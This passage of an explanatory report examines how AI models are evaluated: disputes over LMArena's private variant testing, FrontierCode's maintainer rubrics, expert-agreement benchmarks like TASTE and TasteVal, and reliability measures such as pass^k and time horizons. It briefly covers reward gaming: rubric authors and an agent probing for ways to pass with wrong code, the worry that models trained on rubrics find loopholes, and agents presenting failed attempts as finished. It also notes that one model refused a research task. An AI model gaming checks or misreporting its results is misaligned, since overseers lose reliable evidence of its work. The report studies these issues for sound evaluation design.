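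LMArena had a better argument about the size of the effect. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which agrees with the calculation above. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains from a simulation, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for ten variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena pointed out that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose.

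Real variants do differ, however. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of another Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059. New votes would remove any part of that gap that came from luck, but a variant that voters really prefer will keep its advantage. LMArena considers this a good outcome because it helps developers find their best model. That is true if the variant gives better answers, but one that wins mainly by using more emojis may not be the best model for a customer's work.

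Some developers also had more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while the developers of 83 open-weight models had together received 30%. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture with 70% LMArena data, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes.

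The two sides also disagreed about whether the testing was secret. LMSYS (2024) had announced in March 2024 that developers could test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. LMArena said that every developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and promised to say so explicitly in future.

Since September 2025, Arena has labelled a model "preliminary" if its developer tested it anonymously before release, and the label stays until the model collects enough new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the rules as of 30 April 2026. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before releasing a model must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. This should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. But developers may still test several variants privately,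 and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants and publish every score.

### The case for votes

Even critics such as Singh and colleagues wrote in slides about their paper that evaluation by large numbers of users "can provide a valuable signal" when done right. Visitors write new prompts every day, so a developer cannot train on all the questions in advance. Voting also avoids hidden tests, which might reject a correct answer. Arena limits the influence of common prompts by discarding extra copies, and in September 2025 it began to exclude users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. LMArena has also published its rating code and samples of votes, so outsiders can check how the ratings are calculated.

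For someone choosing a chatbot for the general public, a clear and friendly answer is part of what makes the product good. The ranking for expert-level prompts may come closer to professional judgement, since a person who can write a detailed specialist question is more likely to recognise a good answer. However, Arena selects these prompts by their content and does not test the voter's knowledge.

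Votes seem to separate models better when voters can try out the result. On Arena's web development leaderboard, voters compare working websites and applications. Fable 5.2 led its predecessor, Fable 5.1, by 96 points there in the week of 9–15 November, which implies that voters would choose its work 63% of the time. The two models were level on the chat leaderboard a week later. The web development ranking is also closer to Artificial Analysis's, with Fable 5.2 first and Opus 5.5 second. Fable 5.2's low chat ranking is therefore probably due more to the requests than to voting itself. Still, voters can try a website without noticing that its code will be hard to maintain.

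For longer tasks, Arena relies less on votes. Its agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, uses signs of success or failure in real sessions, such as whether the user downloads the files, expresses disapproval or has to repeat a request. Fable 5.2 leads this ranking too, scoring 27% against 19% for Opus 5.5.

Such signals can also reward the wrong thing. The "steerability" signal originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made many mistakes had many chances to score, and one that made none earned no credit. Arena changed the calculation on 30 September. On 12 October it fixed a similar fault in its measure of command-line errors, which had given no credit to models that made no such errors.

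## Attempts to measure taste directly

Several groups have tried to test models for taste, meaning what an expert in the field would choose, whereas Arena's votes record what a large and varied public likes. Such tests are difficult to design because several pieces of work can all satisfy the instructions, leaving no single right answer. Experts also disagree. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. Many experts recognise good work more easily than they can explain what makes it good, so written criteria are incomplete. Once developers know the criteria, they can also train models to satisfy them without necessarily improving the models' judgement.

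Some test designers turn experts' standards into a checklist, while others have judges compare two pieces of work side by side. One recent benchmark measures how well a model's choices turn out, rather than people's opinions of them.

### A checklist written by maintainers

FrontierCode, which supplies 15% of the Artificial Analysis index, uses a checklist. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding company Cognition built the first version. More than 20 maintainers of open-source software wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. A model gets the same background as a human contributor and has to work out much of what the maintainer wants.

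Each task has a rubric with two kinds of criteria. Blockers cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging a change, such as a bug, slow code or edits to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover qualities a maintainer would like but might not insist on, such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, so a change that misses only non-blockers worth 20% of the total weight scores 80%.

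Cognition checks the criteria with six methods:

| Method | What it checks | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Whether the change works | Runs the maintainer's tests on the new code |
| Adaptive classical | Whether a change works when many designs are valid | A language model adjusts the tests or the code so that details such as function names match, then the tests run |
| Command | Whether the project still builds and meets its style checks | Runs a command that must finish without an error |
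| Reverse-classical | Whether the model's own tests are useful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Whether the change touches only what it needs to | Limits the files and number of lines, sometimes with a language model's check |
| Prompt | Code quality | A language model reviews the change against a written criterion |

Two of these methods address faults in older benchmarks. Adaptive tests should accept a correct fix that uses a different function name, which SWE-bench Verified sometimes rejected. However, a language model that edits a test to fit a submission could also stop the test from catching a real mistake. The reverse-classical method catches tests that pass whether or not the change works.

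Working code can still fail on a point of design, as in one task from jsonschema, a C++ program. The model has to create a function called LOG_WARNING that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and sends it to standard error, the usual channel for error messages. It must then use the function for every warning in the program. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to standard error.

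The user sees the same text either way. But if a maintainer later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would end up there. A blocker requires the whole message to go through the function, so Opus's change scores zero.

It is debatable whether this is a failure of taste. The task said to use the function for every warning, so a strict reader could conclude that Opus simply did not follow instructions. A more relaxed maintainer might have merged the change and tidied it later. The score of zero depends on one expert's decision to make this point a blocker.

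Lu and colleagues also had people try to cheat the rubrics. Each task's author posed as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tried to pass with a wrong or incomplete change, and Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looked for further loopholes. The author then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference one. If it failed, the rubric was too rigid. Finally, the author wrote four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores spread from 0 to 100%. These steps should remove the obvious loopholes, but a model trained on such rubrics over thousands of attempts might find others.

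### What FrontierCode found

In June 2026, Cognition reported scores for the 50 hardest tasks, the 100 hardest and all 150. Simple subtraction turns these into approximate scores for three separate groups of 50:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% |

Opus 4.8 was the best model overall and Kimi K2.6 the best open-weight one. On the easiest third of the tasks they were fairly close, so programmers could reasonably disagree about whether Opus was much better, depending on how hard their work was. GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% on the hardest 50 tasks but used as little as a quarter of the tokens Opus did.

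The second version came out on 27 October 2026 with 132 tasks. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1, and each task has 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, meaning whether the model meets requirements that a careful programmer would infer from the existing code. For example, if a task reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists elsewhere, the model should fix both. In the earlier online shop example, the patch that corrected the tax at checkout but left refunds wrong would fail such a criterion.

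| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Kimi K3 was about ten points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 of FrontierCode and 28 points behind on version 2.0. The tasks also became longer and more varied between versions, so the wider gap may not reflect a difference in taste that the older version missed. As with the all-or-nothing marking on GDP.pdf, the additional blockers alone would lower scores a good deal, and would lower them more for a model that makes slightly more ordinary mistakes. Because FrontierCode combines correctness and quality in one score, readers can't tell from the total which of them a model lacks.

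Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. It sells Devin and, according to its *Research* page, trains its own models for software engineering, including SWE-1.6. SWE-2, presumably the successor to SWE-1.6, fell from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0, so Cognition probably did not design the new version to favour its own model. However, the company still benefits from the message that programming is far from solved and that existing benchmarks cannot measure quality.

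Lu and colleagues call FrontierCode's scores "the most accurate ranking currently available". Their evidence is an 81% reduction in grading mistakes, but they define it inconsistently. They describe it once as the reduction in false positives (bad changes that pass) compared with SWE-bench Pro, and elsewhere as the reduction in all misclassifications, including good changes that fail, compared with "other leading benchmarks". SWE-bench Pro is also easy to improve on, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Even if FrontierCode makes far fewer grading mistakes, its ranking could still be a poor guide to how models perform on work unlike its tasks. Cognition does not plan to publish the tasks, so outsiders cannot count the mistakes themselves.

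Differences in harness add some uncertainty. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition ran models in different products, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. Artificial Analysis has since run version 2.0 in its own harness and got almost the same results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so these two models' scores do not seem to depend much on who runs the test. This agreement does not show that the rubrics capture what maintainers want, because both companies used Cognition's tasks. Maintainers who had not written the rubrics could check that by reviewing passing changes without knowing their source, as in METR's study.

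### Office work compared side by side

AA-Briefcase combines a checklist with direct comparison. Artificial Analysis had industry experts build simulated projects that last several weeks, each with many linked tasks and thousands of files. The files include chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and large data exports, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The model has to find the relevant information in them and produce finished documents.

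Artificial Analysis then grades each submission in three ways. A pass-or-fail rubric covers whether the model followed the instructions, found requirements hidden in the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. For analytical quality, judges compare the submission with another model's and choose the more thorough, rigorous and well-supported one. For presentation, they choose the one that looks more professional. The firm combines the three results into the benchmark's Elo score.

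An Elo score compares the quality of models' work but doesn't measure whether that work is good enough. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate, yet The Decoder reports that it met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model reached 50%. A manager who cares more about whether a report is correct than how it looks also needs to see the three grades separately.

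eesel AI's *What is AA-Briefcase?* names the three AI judges at launch as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Drawing them from three companies does not remove biases that all three share. Researchers who compared model judges with people have examined preferences for long answers and for answers in a certain position, as *DesignTaste* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. A preference for length would be easy to miss here because the judges are supposed to reward thoroughness.

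The number of tasks also makes the results look more certain than they are. Artificial Analysis published a fifth project as an example and does not count it, so the 91 official tasks apparently come from only four projects. A model that happens to suit one project would score higher on many tasks at once.

### How often experts and model judges agree

A model judge is useful only if it chooses as experts would, but experts do not always agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this agreement in *TASTE*, using research proposals in AI safety. Experienced researchers read pairs of proposals written by AI models and picked the better one. At first, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their judgements. Among the judgements made with strong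 confidence, agreement rose to 68%.

Even 68% may sound too low for a useful test, but two people who are both usually right can disagree quite often. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each expert finds it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 80%, they agree 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04). A model that always picked the better proposal would score only 80% if graded against any one of these experts' choices. The 53% agreement before the discussions corresponds to a p of about 62%.

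The final benchmark has 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would score 77% on it. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, but 48% at low reasoning effort. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a model's score is about five points, so Fable 5 was probably better than chance and clearly below the estimate for researchers.

In the discussion of *TASTE* on LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers could talk to each other and change their minds but the models could not. The reply was that this was true, but that changing a model's reasoning effort was a more principled way to give it extra time. The filtering also favours the researchers because it removes judgements they were unsure about and leaves pairs on which other researchers are more likely to agree. This makes the answer key more trustworthy but also removes many of the close calls where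 people most want an expert's taste.

High agreement can also be a sign of a flawed test. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined a pilot of their own test, in which three human experts had chosen one work from each of 250 pairs. In the craft categories (books, brands and technology), the experts agreed every time, and all five AI models tested matched them on every pair, because the pairs were too easy. Only the visual category separated the models, with scores of about 84% to 91%.

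The pilot had worse problems. The preferred work came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always chose the first work would have scored 95.6%, and one that relied on words in the file names would have scored 91.2%. Putting the works in random order and renaming the files would fix these problems. Wu and colleagues, at the company Chance AI, deserve credit for reporting the problems, since a reader who saw only a score of 95% might have mistaken it for excellent taste.

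Agreement is lower when the options are closer in quality. Professional designers who compare AI-generated images agree more often than they would by chance, but only moderately. Standard AI judges predict the designers' majority choice poorly, while a small model trained on those choices predicts it much better. So designers' preferences follow patterns that a model can learn, even if no one has put them into words.

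Judging designs is also different from producing them, and a model that can pick the better of two posters may still produce a dull one. *DesignTaste* has models create designs from a brief and scores the results on five explicit qualities. This is closer to what Alderson wanted when he noticed that most models' websites looked alike.

Model judges do much better on narrow questions. On the spreadsheet criteria of *MBABench-2.0*, for example, the AI judge agreed with human experts 96.4% of the time. That is far above Fable 5's 60% on whole proposals, though many of the spreadsheet verdicts were probably easy. The difference explains why Cognition splits a maintainer's judgement into many small criteria. However, the resulting test ignores anything the maintainer did not think to write down.

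### Research taste measured by results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark covers the last two and scores them by what the experiments achieve. Because it doesn't ask experts for their opinions, it avoids the problem of disagreement between them.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep TasteVal's eight AI research tasks private, but they published a similar task that they did not use. In it, a researcher has about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small language model. The model should predict good-quality text in all nine languages as well as possible. There are many ways to choose the text, and only experiments can show which work.

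The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second AI agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one graphics processor and reports the results without interpreting them. The Researcher then decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model cannot score higher by being a better programmer. If the Researcher leaves out an important detail, the Coder must reject the experiment instead of deciding that detail itself.

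Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They worked with the same Coder under the same limits, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure compares how much computation a model and the best expert needed to reach the same score:

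compute multiplier = expert's processor hours / model's processor hours

If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. When the two runs end at different scores, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the times taken to reach the lower one. A second measure compares the final scores without accounting for efficiency.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to best expert |
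|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.59 (0.33–1.49) | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 (0.31–0.71) | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, but its final results were only 14% better. Which figure matters depends on whether computation is scarce. Kimi K3, lower in the table, came within 11% of the experts' final scores but used computation less than half as efficiently. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and the models' results vary greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight, and when Jaffe and Sherburn compared every model on the other seven, its efficiency multiplier was 2.25.

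The comparison favors the experts in some ways. Each model's result is an average over six runs per task, while the experts' result is their single best run. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay. Splitting the work between two agents doesn't seem to have distorted the results, since Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it directed the Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself.

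These results are strong evidence that taste can be measured. Choosing the next experiment is a typical matter of taste, because many choices are allowed and few are worthwhile, and in this setting the best choices led to measurably better results. One model also outperformed experienced researchers at this part of their job, which makes it hard to maintain that models have no taste. But TasteVal replaces an expert's opinion with a measured outcome, so its method doesn't work for qualities such as the elegance of a piece of code, which have no outcome to measure.

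The experts were still better in some ways. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. The experts also tended to change one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment.

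Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. None of the human submissions had one either. Of these, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a known component. Either the tasks did not require a new idea or 40 hours of computation was too little to develop one.

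### Verifiable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would expect good results on TasteVal. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue that AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and that there is "a growing chasm" between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite their own project, CRUX, in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers.

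A plausible reason for such a gap is that developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is much easier when a program can recognise success. Gradient's *Open vs closed model gap revisited* uses this to explain Kimi K3's uneven results. The model scored 71.6% at extracting answers from long credit agreements, almost the same as Fable 5's 71.8%, but open-weight models still trailed on work that required expertise and judgement.

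Studies of how well models choose research ideas also support Kapoor and colleagues. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal measures only tactical taste. *TASTE*, in which Fable 5 scored 60%, tests a more strategic choice between whole proposals, and researchers did clearly better on it. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched human research communities on broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches.

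*IdeaTaste* may underestimate the models, however, because it gives no credit for a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026. Researchers also had an advantage in predicting the next year's papers, since they had already started some of them. Models came closer to people in an Anthropic measurement based on real research sessions, described in the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*. Claude Opus 4.7's proposal for the next step came out better than the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. This account is second-hand, but it fits the pattern that models do better at choosing the next step of a project than at choosing the project.

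There is good evidence of a gap between the two kinds of work, but much weaker evidence that it is growing. The rejected papers show how agents performed at only one time, so they cannot show a trend. TasteVal provides a small test of whether the gap is growing. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn created "messy" versions in which the Researcher could not see its score or the data for calculating it, so it had to invent its own measure of progress.

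| Model | Multiplier with visible score | Multiplier with hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Improvement between the models | about 8 times | about 9 times |

Hiding the score cut both models' efficiency by half or more, as Kapoor and colleagues would predict. But the newer model improved on the older one proportionally about as much on the messy tasks as on the normal ones. With only four tasks, this is far from conclusive. The experts did not attempt the messy versions, so it is also unclear how much hiding the score would have reduced their efficiency. The tasks still had a score, even though the Researcher could not see it, which makes them less open-ended than writing a research paper.

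Scores have also risen quickly on tests that try to capture experts' judgement. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks in June 2026. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1, probably on the same set. Some of that improvement may come from more correct code or from training on similar tasks.

How fast research taste appears to be improving also depends on the measure used. On TasteVal, the leading models' compute multiplier, which measures efficiency, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts, which measure the quality of the result, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

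Open-ended work can also become verifiable. Whether a code change fits a project's design was an open-ended question until maintainers wrote criteria that a program could apply. Developers can now use similar rubrics as rewards in training. This will probably make models better at meeting the criteria maintainers wrote down, such as sending a whole warning through one function, but it may help less with those they left out.

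## Why an average score says little about reliability

Most scores in public rankings are averages over many tasks and attempts. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs five of the nine tests in its index three or five times, but averages the results. The two invoice-processing assistants succeeded equally often but needed very different amounts of supervision, and that kind of difference would not be visible in an average.

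### The parts of reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long treated reliability as several separate properties. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply the same approach to AI agents. Their measures cover everything in this table except truthful reporting:

| Part | Question | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the model get the same result when it repeats a task? | Share of tasks on which every attempt succeeds |
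| Robustness | Does rewording the request change the result? | Success rate on reworded requests divided by success rate on the originals |
| Calibration | Does the model's confidence match its accuracy? | Gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Severity | How much harm do its errors do? | Probability of breaking a rule × average severity |
| Truthful reporting | Does the model admit that it failed? | Share of failed attempts that it presents as finished |

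Some of these measures can mislead when used alone. For example, Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate. The score is 0 when p is 50%, and 1 when the model either always succeeds or always fails.

The severity measure multiplies the chance of a failure by its severity, so a 1% chance of a disaster (severity 1) and a 4% chance of a minor breach (severity 0.25) both come to 0.01. Rabanser and colleagues keep this measure out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters.

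### Success once and success every time

Two similar-looking measures describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where tests can pick out the attempt that worked. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced it because a company needs to treat every customer with the same request correctly. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent:

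pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over all its tasks. Suppose model A succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Model B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and succeeds a quarter of the time on the rest, so its average is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85%. With eight attempts per task:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 85% |
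| pass@8 | almost 100% | 98% |
| pass^8 | 0.9^8 = 43% | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25^8 = 80% |

Model B is like the assistant that always failed on handwritten invoices. A company using it could learn which jobs to give to a person, whereas a company using Model A would need someone to check every job.

But A is better for varied, one-off work, where the average is the right measure. If a user gives each model one attempt at each of eight different tasks, chosen at random, A completes all eight 43% of the time and B 27% of the time (0.85^8).

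Researchers have to estimate pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all k attempts at a task, from a limited number of attempts. If a model succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, raising its 90% success rate to the eighth power gives a pass^8 of 43%, but this method overestimates pass^8 on average. *τ-bench* instead calculates the share of all possible sets of eight attempts that contain no failures, which is 35% here.

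### Twenty attempts at the same task

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to software. The model talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. A program then compares the database with the correct result, and any wrong, missing or extra change counts as a failure. These are the results for eight of the models:

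| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 79% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 91% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 87% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 89% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 71% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 94% | 13% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 52% | 89% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 56% | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average score, but Astra always succeeded on 231 tasks, sometimes on 129 and never on 147. Kimi K3 always succeeded on 68, sometimes on 408 and never on 31. Kimi would complete more tasks for someone who can check the results and try again, but Astra would be much better for someone who wants to leave a model alone with familiar tasks.

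The ranking changes a good deal when models are ordered by how many tasks they solved every time instead of by average score. Astra moves from fifth to second. Claude Opus 4.6 finishes slightly ahead of Kimi K3, although its average was 25 points lower. *SEATauBench* (2026) separates consistency from average ability by dividing pass^k by the average success rate. On these results, that ratio is 0.78 for Astra and 0.23 for Kimi K3.

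Li and colleagues counted technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed attempts. A 5% rate of such errors would leave even a perfect model with only 36% of tasks solved all 20 times. But occasional technical errors cannot explain Kimi's result, because Kimi succeeded in only about 55% of its attempts on the 408 tasks with mixed results. Faulty tasks do not explain the 147 tasks that Astra failed every time either, since Kimi solved at least 116 of them at least once.

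A model's consistency can also depend on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at analytical tasks. Some tasks apparently required the agent to go ahead, and others required it to stop. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent when it should go ahead, and Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent when it should stop.

Even pass^k is an average over tasks, so a new version of a model can improve its score while failing tasks the old version handled well. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares repeated runs task by task. This is more useful than an overall score for a company whose work depends on a few particular tasks.

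### How errors add up over long tasks

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result:

probability of success = p^n

On a task that requires 100 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time. Another model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. The two models would differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps.

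METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing steps together than with the individual steps. The formula shows how this can happen even when no single step is hard.

However, the formula assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, while a good agent can notice and repair them. If the agent that errs on 1% of steps repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes models' progress on longer tasks mainly to their greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes.

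Failure to recover was also the most common problem Li and colleagues found. In one attempt, an employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to make changes. The agent confirmed he was eligible and tried to grant him access, but got an error because he already had an account. It never found a way around the error.

On average, in 80% of a model's failures, it did not recover from an error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. That figure may overstate how often this caused the failure, because Li and colleagues counted every case in which it happened, even if something else had also gone wrong.

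Mistakes can also be linked in a way that makes an agent less likely to fix them. An agent that misreads the request at the start may carry out every later step correctly and never see an error message. It may well misread the request again on the next attempt. If so, it will tend to fail every time on some tasks rather than occasionally on all of them.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's attempts at tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If mistakes were equally likely at every step of every task, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results.

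### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR's maintainer study used time horizons for a 50% success rate. METR also calculates them for 80%, which shows how much shorter a task must be for a model to complete it more reliably. To find both, METR fits a curve that predicts a model's success rate from how long human experts take to do a task, then finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

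For GPT-5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post. If the chance of failure were constant for every minute of work, the two would be related like this:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 × 50% horizon

If the risk of failure simply compounded with task length, GPT-5 would have an 80% chance of completing a 44-minute task, almost twice the length METR estimates. Some short tasks are hard for the model and some long ones are easy, so a user who wants 80% success has to choose much shorter tasks than this calculation suggests.

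Models can also rank differently on the two horizons. tdo reports a longer 50% horizon for Grok 4 than for OpenAI's o3 (1 hour 50 minutes compared with 1 hour 32 minutes), but a longer 80% horizon for o3.

Such small differences deserve little weight, because METR does not measure a model's 80% horizon separately. It uses one curve with two parameters, so better results on hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon (METR, 2026). Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly harder for AI. If a model's success rate is close to 80% throughout that range, a small change in its results could move its 80% horizon by many minutes.

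Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The estimated rate of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Newer models are even harder to measure because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

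Many unsupervised jobs require far more than 80% success. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 99% of the time. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If GPT-5's chance of failure per minute were constant, its 99% horizon would be about two minutes.

Results from real work suggest a similar problem. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research. Agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

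Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI to estimate an 80% horizon for the same kind of work. His figures imply about 12 minutes, whereas extrapolating METR's trend gives almost 27 hours. METR did not measure the 27 hours, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Researchers may also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, which would make the agents look worse. Even so, agents that complete nearly half of multi-hour tasks may need a person to check their work on much shorter ones.

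### Confidence and invented answers

A model that fails often can still be useful if it gives low confidence ratings when it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues prompted models to rate their confidence after each task. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% confidence.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence ratings don't help users decide which tasks to check. This happens, for example, when it rates its confidence at 80% on every task and succeeds on 80% of them. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. On this measure, the model in the example would do no better than chance. In their tests, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination improved on one benchmark but not on the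 other.

For factual questions, readers need both of AA-Omniscience's scores, accuracy and the non-hallucination rate. In another invented example, two models each get 100 questions. Model C answers 80 correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, the same rate as GPT-6.2 Astra. Model D answers 40 correctly and gives wrong answers to 20% of the rest, so both models give about 12 wrong answers.

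| Per 100 questions | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 12 |
| Questions declined | 8 | 48 |
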